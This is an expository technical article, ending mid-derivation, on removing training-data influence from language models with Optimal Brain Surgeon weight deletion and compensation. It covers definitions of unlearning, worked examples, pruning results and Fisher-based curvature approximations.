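# Unlearning in language models with Optimal Brain Surgeon and Fisher-based weight compensation, and how fine-tuning weakens the curvature approximation

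## What it means to remove a training influence by editing weights

Machine unlearning means removing the effect of chosen training data from an existing model. A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, a word or a piece of one, from the text before it. Training sets the network's weights, often billions of numbers, which store whatever the model learned from the training text. Sometimes a developer has to remove part of what the model learned, for example because a person invokes the European Union's right to erasure, a newspaper sues over copied articles, or the developer discovers that someone planted harmful examples in the training data.

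*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains that nobody can cleanly locate a single training example in a model's weights, so the sure way to remove one is to train a new model without it. For a large model, this costs roughly as much as the original training, and the next deletion request would require retraining again. Researchers are therefore looking for ways to edit the existing weights directly.

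Optimal Brain Surgeon is one such edit. It deletes a weight and adjusts all the others so that the network's error rises as little as possible. Hassibi and Stork introduced it in the early 1990s, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, to shrink neural networks. *ZK-APEX* (Maheri, Cotterill and colleagues, 2025) applies the same procedure to unlearning, deleting the weights most closely tied to the unwanted data and adjusting the rest to repair the damage elsewhere. Whether this removes an influence depends partly on what "remove" means, and partly on whether an approximation made for small networks, trained until their error stopped falling, still holds for a language model that has gone through several rounds of training.

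### Two goals under one name

The forget set contains the training examples whose influence must be removed. The retain set is the data on which the model's behaviour should not change. Strictly, this is all the rest of the training data, but in practice it is often a sample or a stand-in such as encyclopedia text. The retrained reference is the model the developer would get by repeating all the training without the forget set.

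Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that "machine unlearning" should mean only producing a model that is indistinguishable from the retrained reference. Because the starting weights and the order of the data vary randomly, their definition compares the distributions of possible unlearned and retrained models. Exact unlearning requires these distributions to be equal, while approximate unlearning requires the distance between them to stay below a chosen tolerance. This distance can be based on the models' weights or their behaviour. Maheri and colleagues compare behaviour using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

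Much work on language models pursues output suppression, which means making unwanted outputs unlikely. McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, write that goal as

$$\max_{\theta}\; L_F(\theta)\;-\;\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in \text{retain}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{original}}(\cdot|x),\,p_{\theta}(\cdot|x))\big].$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights, $L_F$ rises as the outputs in the forget set become less likely, and $\gamma$ sets how heavily to penalise changes on the retain set. The formula does not include the retrained reference. The two aims differ enough that *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) sorts the whole field by this difference.

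Yoon and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example. Suppose a developer, without permission, trains a model on worked mathematical solutions that another company's model generated, and the developer's model gets better at mathematics. The other company demands removal, so the developer edits the model to refuse every problem in the disputed set. Accuracy on those problems drops to zero, which is a complete success on a test of suppression. But the model still solves as many new problems of the same kind as it did before the edit. It therefore doesn't match the retrained reference, which would attempt the disputed problems and probably get some right, and would solve fewer of the new ones if the disputed data was what raised the score.

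*Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) reports that templated refusals and extreme spikes in perplexity (a measure of how improbable a text is under the model) let an outsider infer with high confidence what the forget set contained.

Successful removal doesn't guarantee suppression either. Bogen and colleagues point out that a model retrained without any text containing a particular phone number can still generate that number, because the remaining data includes many other phone numbers. If the removed text contains a fact that also appears in data the developer may lawfully keep, the retrained reference model will output that fact, and a correct removal should not change that answer.

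Suppression is enough for many purposes, and Yoon and colleagues concede this when the only concern is what users can extract. But they caution that suppressed content often comes back after a little further training or after quantization, which rounds the weights to save memory. They also say that a developer who can't afford to retrain a frontier model just to check an edit can use a stated substitute, such as the last version of the model saved before the forget set entered training.

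A harder problem is that the reference is only as well defined as the forget set. Bogen and colleagues ask whether retraining without "Spiderman" would mean leaving out only the copyrighted images or also photographs of people in Halloween costumes. When a developer wants to remove a capability but can't say which texts produced it, there is no definite reference to approximate, and the developer can only test whether the capability is suppressed.

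### A reference for a model trained in stages

Developers train language models in stages, each starting from the weights the previous stage produced. The first stage, pretraining, uses most of the computing power and trains the model to predict the next token across a vast body of text. Post-training then prepares the model for use. It includes supervised fine-tuning, which continues training on demonstrations of good answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes successful attempts more likely.

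*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes an openly documented family of models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The largest model, with 375 billion weights, was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens. A middle stage added about 1.9 trillion tokens, chosen more carefully and with longer documents, and post-training then took 13.3 days. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) notes that frontier models now usually have such a middle stage. According to the International AI Safety Report, as reported in heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements in capability increasingly come from post-training.

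Suppose the forget set was part of the pretraining data and the model in service has since gone through post-training. Maheri and colleagues define the right reference for this situation in two steps:

$$\theta_r=\arg\min_{\theta} L(\theta;\,D_r),\qquad \theta^{*}=P(\theta_r;\,D_p).$$

The first step trains a base model on $D_r$, the pretraining data without the forget set. The second applies the original post-training procedure $P$, with its own data $D_p$, to that model. (In their setting, a company ships a model to phones and each phone adapts it to its owner, but the structure is the same.) A developer who stopped after the first step would be comparing a finished assistant with a base model, and most of the difference between them would come from the missing post-training rather than from removing the forget set.

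$P$ is a procedure, which matters especially for reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its own training data. Attempts recorded from the original model may contain traces of the forget set, and replaying them could reintroduce its influence. Producing the reference therefore requires running $P$ again from the new base model, with newly generated attempts.

The order of the training stages matters as well. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025), Yu, He and colleagues fine-tuned models of 1 to 14 billion weights on the same four datasets, placing a safety dataset first, second, third or last. They then applied the same unlearning procedures to that dataset in each case, including gradient ascent, which takes training steps that make the forget set less likely. In an 8-billion-weight Llama model, gradient ascent cut the average log-probability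 of the safety refusals by 14.9 when the safety data had come first, but by only 2.9 when it had come last. They also proved that, in a simplified linear model, the predictions from two training orders diverge exponentially as gradient ascent continues, so they cannot both stay close to those of the same retrained model.

Giving each order its own reference, as the two-step definition implies, does not fully solve the problem, because two models that keep moving apart cannot both stay near fixed targets. However, the proof covers only methods that use gradients from the forget set and nothing else. It does not apply to Optimal Brain Surgeon, which also uses information about the data to be preserved.

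A developer could instead edit the base model before post-training it. The reference would be the same, but the removal would have to persist through the later training. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey by Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), concludes that existing model evaluations are not enough to establish that removal persists through subsequent updates.

### Loss, gradient and curvature

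Editing weights by formula requires using calculus to predict how an edit will change the loss, the number that training is designed to lower. For a language model, the loss is usually the average negative log-probability of the correct next token, so a lower loss means better prediction. The gradient $g$ lists the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes the curvature of the loss, meaning how those slopes change as the weights move.

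With these two objects, a second-order Taylor expansion estimates the effect of changing the weights $w$ by an amount $\delta$:

$$L(w+\delta)-L(w)=g^{\top}\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta+R.$$

The first term on the right is linear in $\delta$, the second is quadratic, and $R$ is the remainder. If the Hessian varies smoothly near $w$, the size of $R$ is at most a constant times the cube of the length of $\delta$.

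A network with one weight shows how the pieces behave. Let its loss be

$$L(w)=\tfrac12(w-1)^2+0.1\,(w-1)^3.$$

At $w=1$ the loss has a local minimum, with zero slope and a curvature of 1. For a reduction of 0.1 in the weight, the quadratic term gives a rise in loss of $\tfrac12\times 0.1^2=0.0050$, close to the true rise of 0.0049. Deleting the weight changes it by −1. The quadratic term then gives a rise of 0.50, which is a quarter higher than the true rise of 0.40.

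Suppose later training on another task moves the weight to 1.2, where this loss has a slope of 0.212 and a curvature of 1.12. Still assuming a slope of zero, and so using only the quadratic term, gives much worse results.

| Weight before the edit | Change | Predicted change in loss (quadratic term alone) | True change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | −0.10 | +0.0050 | +0.0049 |
| 1.0 | −1.00 | +0.500 | +0.400 |
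| 1.2 | −0.12 | +0.0081 | −0.0175 |
| 1.2 | −1.20 | +0.806 | +0.379 |

In the third row even the sign is wrong: the quadratic term predicts damage, and the edit in fact lowers the loss.

The expansion therefore reduces to its quadratic term when the gradient is close to zero at the current weights (stationarity) and the change is small. A small change doesn't make up for a lack of stationarity, because as an edit shrinks, the quadratic term shrinks with the square of its size and the linear term only in proportion to it. A neglected gradient therefore matters relatively more for small edits.

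Hassibi and Stork assumed both conditions. They started from a network trained to a local minimum, where the linear term vanishes, and ignored the third-order and higher terms. Each assumption needs checking for a language model. Pretraining on trillions of tokens generally ends when the planned data runs out, whether or not the gradient has vanished. Post-training then lowers a different loss, without any constraint that keeps the gradient of the pretraining loss near zero. Whether the linear term vanishes therefore depends on which data the loss is computed on. Maheri and colleagues assume the gradient is zero on data from the last training stage, which is more plausible than assuming it for earlier data because the model has just been trained to fit the last stage.

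McKinney and colleagues avoid the first condition for the retain set by replacing the loss with the KL divergence between the model's outputs before and after the edit. This divergence is zero when nothing changes and can never be negative, so its gradient at the current weights is exactly zero however the model was trained. But it treats the current model as the standard, including anything the forget set contributed to it. Interpreting the resulting step as an approximation to retraining still requires assuming that training had converged, and McKinney and colleagues say that they typically do not know how large the resulting error is.

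Deleting a weight sets it to zero, so the weight's value determines the size of the change. A weight of 0.3, for example, must change by −0.3. The bound on $R$ also depends on the length of the whole vector $\delta$, so millions of tiny deletions can add up to a large edit.

With many weights, the Hessian also has off-diagonal entries, which measure how changing one weight alters the slope for another. These entries make repair possible because they identify which surviving weights can offset a deletion. Their number is also the main practical obstacle. Even the smallest K2-Horizon model has more than a billion weights, so its Hessian has over $10^{18}$ entries. Researchers therefore use compact substitutes, many of them based on the Fisher matrix, an average of products of gradients.

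### The appeal of a formula

When a quadratic approximates the loss, the best adjustment is the solution to a system of linear equations, so a closed-form formula gives the edit directly, with no training loop. According to McKinney and colleagues, the usual methods, which alternate between raising the loss on the forget set and protecting the retain set, need careful tuning to stay stable and judge side effects at each step from a small sample of data. A closed-form deletion has fewer settings, chiefly how many weights to delete and how strongly to stabilise the matrix inversion. It is also repeatable, since the same weights, mask and curvature estimate give the same edit. Maheri and colleagues need that property because they want a phone to prove to the model's provider that it carried out a removal. Ordinary training picks its batches of data at random, so a dishonest party can choose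 retained examples whose gradients imitate those of the deleted ones. A fixed formula leaves no such choice, and for an image model the proof took about two hours to generate. The proof shows that the phone applied the agreed formula to the agreed weights. It does not show whether the forget set still affects the model's predictions, which Maheri and colleagues leave to experiment.

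## Deriving the Optimal Brain Surgeon update

Optimal Brain Surgeon began as a method of pruning, which shrinks a network by deleting weights. The loss can depend heavily on a small weight and hardly at all on a large one, so deleting the smallest weights first often removes the wrong ones.

### Scoring each weight on its own

Around 1990, Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, proposed ranking weights by saliency, the amount by which the training loss rises when a weight goes to zero. Measuring it directly would mean deleting each weight in turn and re-evaluating the network every time, so they predicted it from the quadratic expansion instead. Like Hassibi and Stork after them, they dropped the gradient and higher-order terms. They also ignored the off-diagonal entries of the Hessian. Each weight then contributes to the loss separately, and deleting weight $q$ costs

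$$s_q=\tfrac12 H_{qq}\,w_q^2 .$$

Optimal Brain Damage deletes the weights with the lowest scores and leaves the others unchanged. It relies on later retraining to compensate for the deletions.

Le Cun and colleagues tried this on a network with 2,578 adjustable weights that read handwritten digits. The predicted rise in loss matched the true rise for roughly the first 800 deletions, about 30% of the weights. After that, the true loss climbed faster than predicted. They attributed this to the neglected off-diagonal entries, which matter more as deletions accumulate, and the neglected higher-order terms, which matter more once larger weights are deleted. With retraining, the network could lose 1,500 weights and perform almost as well as before.

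### Compensating for a deletion

Hassibi and Stork found large off-diagonal entries in the Hessian of every network they examined. Deleting one weight therefore changes the best values of the remaining weights, and Optimal Brain Surgeon corrects them in the same step.

The change $\delta$ must take weight $q$ to zero, so its $q$-th entry has to be $-w_q$. Among all the changes that do this, the best one raises the loss least:

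$$\min_{\delta}\ \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta\quad\text{subject to}\quad e_q^{\top}\delta+w_q=0,$$

where $e_q$ is a vector with a 1 in position $q$ and zeros elsewhere. The standard way to solve such a problem is to add the constraint to the objective, multiplied by an unknown number $\lambda$ (a Lagrange multiplier):

$$\mathcal{L}(\delta,\lambda)=\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta+\lambda\,(e_q^{\top}\delta+w_q).$$

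Setting the derivative with respect to $\delta$ to zero gives $H\delta+\lambda e_q=0$, and therefore $\delta=-\lambda H^{-1}e_q$. The $q$-th entry of this vector is $-\lambda[H^{-1}]_{qq}$. It must equal $-w_q$, so $\lambda=w_q/[H^{-1}]_{qq}$. Substituting this value gives the change to the weights and the resulting rise in loss:

$$\delta=-\frac{w_q}{[H^{-1}]_{qq}}\,H^{-1}e_q,\qquad \Delta L=\frac{w_q^2}{2\,[H^{-1}]_{qq}} .$$

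The vector $H^{-1}e_q$ is column $q$ of the inverse Hessian, and it contains the adjustment for every surviving weight. Hassibi and Stork compute how much deleting each weight would increase the error, delete the weight with the smallest increase, adjust the remaining weights, and recompute the inverse. They repeat this until deleting any weight would increase the error substantially.

The derivation also needs the loss to curve upwards in every direction, as the blog post *Optimal Brain Surgeon* points out. The original paper used this condition without stating it. If the loss is flat in some direction, the Hessian has no inverse. If it curves downwards in some direction, the formula may return a point that is not a minimum. Hassibi and Stork did note that the Hessian of a real network is normally not invertible, and they used an invertible approximation.

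To see what compensation saves, compare the two costs. Writing $r$ for all the weights other than $q$,

$$\frac{1}{[H^{-1}]_{qq}}=H_{qq}-H_{qr}H_{rr}^{-1}H_{rq}.$$

The left side replaces $H_{qq}$ in the Optimal Brain Damage score. It is the curvature along weight $q$ when the other weights are free to readjust, and it cannot exceed $H_{qq}$. Deleting a weight therefore raises the loss less when other weights can compensate for it. If all the off-diagonal entries of $H$ are zero, the other weights cannot compensate, and the formula reduces to Optimal Brain Damage. If the diagonal entries are also all equal, the method deletes the weight with the smallest magnitude.

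Here is the calculation for a network with two weights:

$$w=\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix},\qquad H=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad H^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Deleting the first weight and leaving the second alone raises the loss by $\tfrac12\times2\times1^2=1$. Since $[H^{-1}]_{11}=1$, the Optimal Brain Surgeon update is $-1$ times the first column of $H^{-1}$, or $(-1,+1)$. The weights become $(0,3)$ and the loss rises by 0.5, half as much as when the second weight stays fixed.

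With only two weights, both methods always choose the same one to delete. A third weight can separate them. Suppose all three weights equal 1 and

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}2&1.8&0\\1.8&2&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Optimal Brain Damage gives the three weights scores of 1, 1 and 0.5, so it deletes the third. But the first two weights are near substitutes, so deleting the first and raising the second to 1.9 increases the loss by only 0.19. Deleting the third increases the loss by at least 0.5, no matter how the other weights are adjusted.

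Hassibi and Stork saw errors of this kind in a nine-weight network trained on XOR, the task of detecting when exactly one of two inputs is on. The smallest-weight rule, Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon each chose a different weight to delete. The network pruned by Optimal Brain Surgeon still made no errors and needed no retraining, while the networks pruned by the other two rules could not relearn the task even with retraining. On three larger benchmark problems, Optimal Brain Surgeon cut networks of 58, 39 and 39 weights to 14, 15 and 4 with no loss of accuracy. All these networks were tiny and trained to a minimum, which is close to ideal for the theory.

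### Deleting several weights together

Unlearning will usually mean deleting many weights. The derivation barely changes: there is one constraint, and one multiplier, for each deleted weight. Kurtic, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *The Optimal BERT Surgeon*, worked it out for an arbitrary set $Q$:

$$\delta=-H^{-1}E_Q^{\top}\big([H^{-1}]_{QQ}\big)^{-1}w_Q,\qquad \Delta L=\tfrac12\,w_Q^{\top}\big([H^{-1}]_{QQ}\big)^{-1}w_Q .$$

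Here $w_Q$ is the vector of weights to delete, $E_Q$ is the matrix that selects them from the full weight vector, and $[H^{-1}]_{QQ}$ is the submatrix of the inverse Hessian whose rows and columns correspond to them.

The increase in loss from deleting a group of weights can be far from the sum of the increases from deleting each weight alone. In the two-weight example, deleting only the first weight raises the loss by 0.5 and deleting only the second raises it by 1, both with compensation. Deleting both raises it by 5, because the single deletions had small effects only when the other weight could be adjusted to compensate. Adding the two single updates doesn't delete both weights either. Their sum is $(-1,+1) + (+1,-2) = (0,-1)$, which leaves the weights at $(1,1)$.

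Deleting weights one at a time gives the right answer if each step accounts for the previous one. After the first deletion the second weight is 3, and deleting it raises the loss by $\tfrac12\times1\times3^2=4.5$, which brings the total increase to 5 again. *SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) relies on the fact that, on a quadratic loss with a fixed mask, one-at-a-time deletion ends at exactly the same weights as the group formula.

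The inverse has to change along the way, though. Deleting a weight removes its row and column from the Hessian, and the inverse of the smaller matrix is not the corresponding piece of the old inverse. Frantar, Singh and Alistarh (2022), in *Optimal Brain Compression*, show how to correct it without inverting again. After deleting weight $p$, they compute

$$H^{-1}-\frac{1}{[H^{-1}]_{pp}}\,H^{-1}_{:,p}\,H^{-1}_{p,:}$$

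and drop row and column $p$, where $H^{-1}_{:,p}$ and $H^{-1}_{p,:}$ are column $p$ and row $p$ of the inverse. In the example, this lowers the entry for the second weight from 2 to 1. Someone who kept the old value would predict a cost of 2.25 for the second deletion, half the true figure.

The derivation above takes the mask as given, but there are too many masks to search exhaustively for the best one. In *The LLM Surgeon*, van der Ouderaa, Nagel and colleagues report that a network with 125 million weights, small by current standards, has about $10^{37{,}628{,}749}$ possible masks. They therefore score each candidate as if it were the only deletion, select those with the smallest estimated increase in loss, and then compute a joint compensation for the selected set. The compensation can be optimal for its mask even when the mask is a poor choice.

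### From small networks to language models

For almost three decades, the method was limited to small networks because the inverse Hessian was impractical to compute for larger ones. The original derivation used squared error, but Hassibi, Stork and Wolff (1993) extended the method to general error measures in *Optimal Brain Surgeon*. This extension matters here because language models train on log-probabilities.

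In *WoodFisher* (2020), Singh and Alistarh applied Optimal Brain Surgeon to modern image networks by replacing the Hessian with the empirical Fisher matrix, a version of the Fisher matrix that uses the labels in the data. They removed 80% of the weights of ResNet-50, an image classifier with 25.5 million weights, retraining between rounds of deletion. Accuracy fell from 77.01% to 76.73%. Deleting the smallest weights under the same schedule gave 76.60%, so with plenty of retraining the choice of rule made little difference at that level. WoodFisher also adds up single-weight updates and then forces the deleted positions to zero, which is the shortcut that fails in the two-weight example.

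Kurtic and colleagues applied the group formula to BERT, an early language model for tasks such as answering questions about a passage. They deleted small blocks of neighbouring weights as well as individual ones. Again with retraining, they removed 97% of the weights in BERT's main layers and matched the accuracy of an earlier method that had removed 90%.

Optimal Brain Compression dropped the retraining by changing the objective. For each layer, with weights $W$ and sample inputs $X$, it looks for sparse weights $\widehat W$ that keep the layer's output as close as possible to the original:

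$$\min_{\widehat W}\ \|WX-\widehat WX\|^2 .$$

This error is exactly quadratic in the weights and starts at zero, its minimum, so the Optimal Brain Surgeon formulas are exact for it no matter how poorly the model had converged. However, the objective only measures how closely each layer reproduces its original output, regardless of how much an error in that output affects the final prediction. The Hessian, $2XX^{\top}$, depends on the layer's inputs but not on the training loss.

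SparseGPT made the layer-by-layer approach fast enough for the largest open models of its time. Frantar and Alistarh pruned OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion weights, in about four hours on one graphics processor, using 128 passages of ordinary web text as the sample. Removing half the weights this way, without retraining, slightly improved the model's perplexity on encyclopedia text, from 8.35 to 8.21. Deleting the smallest half of the weights instead raised it to about 43,000. SparseGPT degraded smaller models more, raising perplexity from 27.66 to 36.85 in a version with 125 million weights.

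The LLM Surgeon returned to the training loss, using a compact approximation of its curvature, and removed whole rows and columns of weight matrices. Van der Ouderaa and colleagues compared it with a version of Optimal Brain Damage that used the same kind of curvature approximation but did not update the remaining weights. The figures below are perplexities for the 7-billion-weight Llama 2, which scored 5.12 before pruning.

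| Share of weights removed | No compensation | Compensation within each row or column | Full compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.48 | 5.43 | 5.25 |
| 30% | 15.43 | 10.85 | 7.83 |
| 50% | 46.64 | 25.62 | 15.38 |

Compensation matters more as the deletions grow. The first column doesn't fully isolate its effect, because ignoring correlations also changes which rows and columns seem least harmful to remove, but the change from partial to full compensation supports the same conclusion. In the smallest OPT model, removing 10% of the weights gave 27.97 without compensation and 28.01 with it, so compensation may not help when few weights are removed.

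The assumption of a zero gradient was also less accurate for these larger models. Singh and Alistarh derived a variant that keeps the gradient term, and in an early test on a partly trained network it beat the smallest-weight rule by about 5% in accuracy. Van der Ouderaa and colleagues pruned in up to 40 rounds, re-estimating the curvature each time, and tried fine-tuning briefly between rounds to bring the gradient back towards zero. The fine-tuning helped only their smallest model, whose perplexity also improved when they fine-tuned it without pruning.

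Methods in the Optimal Brain Surgeon family are still used for compression. *A Generalized Optimization Engine (GOE) for Edge AI Inference Acceleration* (2026) describes a toolkit for running networks on small devices, with Optimal Brain Compression as one of its pruning methods.

### What changes when the aim is to forget

Compression aims to preserve all of a model's behaviour. Pruning half of OPT-175B's weights barely changed its average score on five standard tasks, which went from 70.29% to 70.52%. Zeroing many weights therefore need not remove much, although these tests don't show whether any particular memorised passage survived. Unlearning requires the loss to rise on the forget set while staying the same on the retain set, so there are two Hessians to consider, one for each set.

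Take the two-weight network again, and let the Hessian used so far describe the retain loss. Suppose that the forget loss also has zero gradient at the current weights, with one of these two Hessians:

$$H_A=\begin{pmatrix}3&2\\2&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad H_B=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Deleting the first weight without compensation raises the forget loss by 1.5 in either case. The compensation, computed from the retain loss, then adds 1 to the second weight. Splitting the edit into the deletion $d=(-1,0)$ and the compensation $c=(0,+1)$ separates their effects on the forget loss:

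$$\Delta L_F=\tfrac12 d^{\top}H_F\,d+d^{\top}H_F\,c+\tfrac12 c^{\top}H_F\,c .$$

| Forget Hessian | Deletion alone | Interaction | Compensation alone | Total rise in forget loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $H_A$ | 1.5 | −2.0 | +1.0 | 0.5 |
| $H_B$ | 1.5 | 0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |

With $H_A$, compensation undoes two thirds of the forgetting, because the second weight can substitute for the first on both the forget set and the retain set. This is the worst possible outcome for this mask, because applying Optimal Brain Surgeon to the forget loss to protect performance on the forget set would give the same change of $(-1,+1)$. With $H_B$, compensation increases the forgetting, because the second weight cannot substitute for the first on the forget set and changing it does further damage there.

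Unlearning aims for a large rise in forget loss per unit rise in retain loss. Deletion alone raises forget loss by 1.5 and retain loss by 1, a ratio of 1.5. Compensation halves the rise in retain loss to 0.5, and the ratio falls to 1 with $H_A$ but rises to 4 with $H_B$. A developer who looked only at the retain set would see the same improvement in both cases.

In the extreme case, the forget Hessian is a multiple of the retain Hessian. Every edit then raises the forget and retain losses in the same ratio, and neither a better mask nor better compensation can change that ratio. This result assumes the quadratic model with both gradients at zero. A forget loss with a nonzero gradient would behave differently. For example, if the forget loss under $H_B$ sloped downwards along the second weight at a rate of 1, the same compensation would lower the total rise from 2 to 1.

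The data used for the retain Hessian matters for the same reason. Pruning methods usually sample general text, and if that sample includes the forget set, the compensation will partly preserve what the deletion was meant to remove. In the example, adding $H_B$ to the retain Hessian shrinks the compensation from $+1$ to $+0.5$. The forget loss then rises by 1.625 instead of 2 and the retain loss by 0.625 instead of 0.5, so the ratio of forget-loss increase to retain-loss increase drops from 4 to 2.6.

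Even with a high ratio, the edit would not be a removal in the strict sense. The Optimal Brain Surgeon formula does not depend on the retrained reference model's loss on the forget set, so the edited model's loss on that set can end up above the reference value as easily as below it.

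## Estimating the curvature of a large model

The examples in the previous section had only two or three weights, so inverting the Hessian was easy. For a large model, researchers replace the Hessian with a matrix built from first derivatives and then store only a compressed version of that matrix. Both approximations can change which weights the method deletes and how it adjusts the others.

### Gauss-Newton, Fisher and empirical Fisher

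For each context $x$, a language model computes one score per possible next token. These scores, the logits $z$, determine the predicted probabilities $p$. The weights affect the loss only through the logits, so the chain rule splits the Hessian into two parts:

$$H=\mathbb{E}\big[J^{\top}H_z\,J\big]+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k r_k\,\nabla_w^2 z_k\Big].$$

Here $J$ contains the derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights, and $H_z$ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to the logits. The residual $r_k$ is the predicted probability of token $k$, minus 1 if $k$ is the correct token. The first part is the Gauss-Newton matrix, $G$.

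Dropping the second part ignores the curvature of the logits. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) shows that the error is small when the residuals are small. A language model's residuals stay well away from zero because text is never fully predictable, but they can still cancel. If the predicted probabilities match the real frequencies, the residuals for a given context average to zero, and so does the dropped part. $G$ also has no negative curvature, unlike the Hessian of a real network, so any point the Optimal Brain Surgeon update lands on is a minimum of its quadratic model.

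The Fisher matrix averages products of gradients, with the label $\hat y$ drawn from the model's own predictions:

$$F=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat y\sim p(\cdot|x)}\big[g\,g^{\top}\big],\qquad g=\nabla_w\log p(\hat y\,|\,x).$$

For the loss that language models use, $F$ and $G$ are the same matrix because $H_z=\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^{\top}$ does not depend on the correct token. $F$ is also the exact Hessian of the KL divergence between the model's outputs before and after an edit, evaluated at no edit. It is therefore the right Hessian for a developer who wants to keep the model's current outputs on the retain set, whatever the true labels are.

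The empirical Fisher matrix has the same formula, except that the label comes from the data:

$$\widetilde F=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\text{data}}\big[\nabla_w\log p(y|x)\,\nabla_w\log p(y|x)^{\top}\big].$$

Kunstner and colleagues point out that the empirical Fisher, despite its name, is not a sample estimate of $F$, because its labels do not come from the model's distribution. For example, suppose a model chooses between two tokens and has a single weight, which is the difference between their logits. If the model gives one token probability $p$, the curvature of the loss is $p(1-p)$ whichever token is correct, and the Fisher matrix equals it exactly.

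| Predicted probability of the correct token | True curvature and Fisher | Empirical Fisher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |
| 0.50 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.9801 |

If the model predicts a token with probability 0.99 and that token appears 99% of the time, the first and last rows average to 0.0099 and the two matrices match. If the model has memorised a passage, the predicted token appears every time, so the last row never occurs and the empirical Fisher is 99 times too small.

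In general, Kunstner and colleagues require two conditions for the empirical Fisher to match the Hessian at a minimum of the loss: the model must be able to represent the true distribution of the data, and there must be enough data relative to the model's capacity. They consider both unlikely in practice. A network large enough to fit its training data almost perfectly has near-zero gradients on each example, so its empirical Fisher is close to zero while its Hessian generally isn't. High accuracy doesn't ensure a good match either. In their logistic regression examples, the empirical Fisher was badly wrong only for the models that could not represent the true distribution, even though these classified at least 85% of cases correctly, compared with 73% for the model that could. The mismatch can be even worse away from a minimum. On one small regression dataset, update steps computed with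 the two matrices pointed in almost opposite directions.

An error that multiplies the whole matrix by a constant makes Optimal Brain Surgeon's predicted rise in loss wrong, but doesn't change the ranking of the weights or the compensation. Uneven errors are more harmful because they can change both. With a squared-error loss, the empirical Fisher is the Gauss-Newton matrix with each example weighted by its squared residual, and the table shows the same pattern for token probabilities. An empirical Fisher computed on the retain set would therefore mostly protect text that the model predicts badly. If it were computed on the forget set, it would give little weight to memorised passages, which are often what a developer wants to remove.

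However, Singh and Alistarh pruned networks successfully with the empirical Fisher, as did Kurtic and colleagues, but they also retrained the networks after deleting weights, which can repair the effects of a poor matrix. Kunstner and colleagues suggest that the empirical Fisher works in ordinary training because it helps an optimiser cope with noisy gradients. That explanation doesn't apply to a one-off deletion, which has no noisy steps to correct.

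Estimating the true Fisher takes no more computation than estimating the empirical Fisher. At each position in a text, the method samples one token from the model's predictions and computes the gradient as if that token were correct. The resulting estimate is noisy but unbiased. Using the most likely token instead of a random sample introduces a bias, and with squared error, using the most likely output makes every gradient zero. Kunstner and colleagues recommend the true Fisher in virtually all cases, and attribute the empirical Fisher's popularity partly to software that makes the true Fisher inconvenient to compute.

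### What each structure costs

The table covers one weight matrix with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs, which has $N=67{,}108{,}864$ weights. It assumes four bytes per number and a sample of 1,024 passages of 512 tokens, with one gradient per passage for the diagonal and block methods. The last column counts multiplications and ignores constant factors. For comparison, the ordinary forward and backward passes through this matrix take about $10^{14}$ multiplications.

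| Structure | Numbers stored | Memory | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full matrix | $4.5\times10^{15}$ | 18 million GB | $3\times10^{23}$ to invert |
| Diagonal | 67 million | 0.27 GB | $7\times10^{10}$ |
| Blocks of 50 weights | 3.4 billion | 13.4 GB | $3\times10^{12}$ |
| K-FAC | 285 million | 1.1 GB | $1.5\times10^{14}$ |
| Eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC | 352 million | 1.4 GB | $1.6\times10^{15}$ |

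The Fisher diagonal needs only one number per weight, the average squared gradient. Many optimisers already keep a running average of squared gradients during training, and *Fishers for Free?* (2025) reuses it as an estimate of the diagonal. But with a diagonal matrix, Optimal Brain Surgeon reduces to Optimal Brain Damage and loses its compensation step.

Using fewer variables also saves memory. Bao, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Module-Aware Parameter-Efficient Machine Unlearning on Transformers*, attach one switch to each attention head and each filter in a language model. For BERT this gives about 37,000 variables instead of 110 million weights. They estimate an empirical Fisher over the switches, first as a diagonal and then with one block per layer, and use it to choose which parts of the model an unlearning update may change. But this estimate covers only the switches, so it can't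 be used to calculate compensation for individual weights.

A developer can also multiply the Hessian by a vector without computing or storing the full matrix. McKinney and colleagues rejected this method because it works on small batches of data, so the edit would protect only a small part of the retain set.

### Blocks and the Woodbury recursion

Kurtic and colleagues divide the weights into consecutive groups of $B$ and keep only the curvature within each group. This leaves $B\times B$ blocks along the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. They build the inverse directly from $m$ gradients $g_1,\dots,g_m$, starting from damping alone:

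$$F_0^{-1}=\tfrac1\lambda I,\qquad F_i^{-1}=F_{i-1}^{-1}-\frac{(F_{i-1}^{-1}g_i)(F_{i-1}^{-1}g_i)^{\top}}{m+g_i^{\top}F_{i-1}^{-1}g_i}.$$

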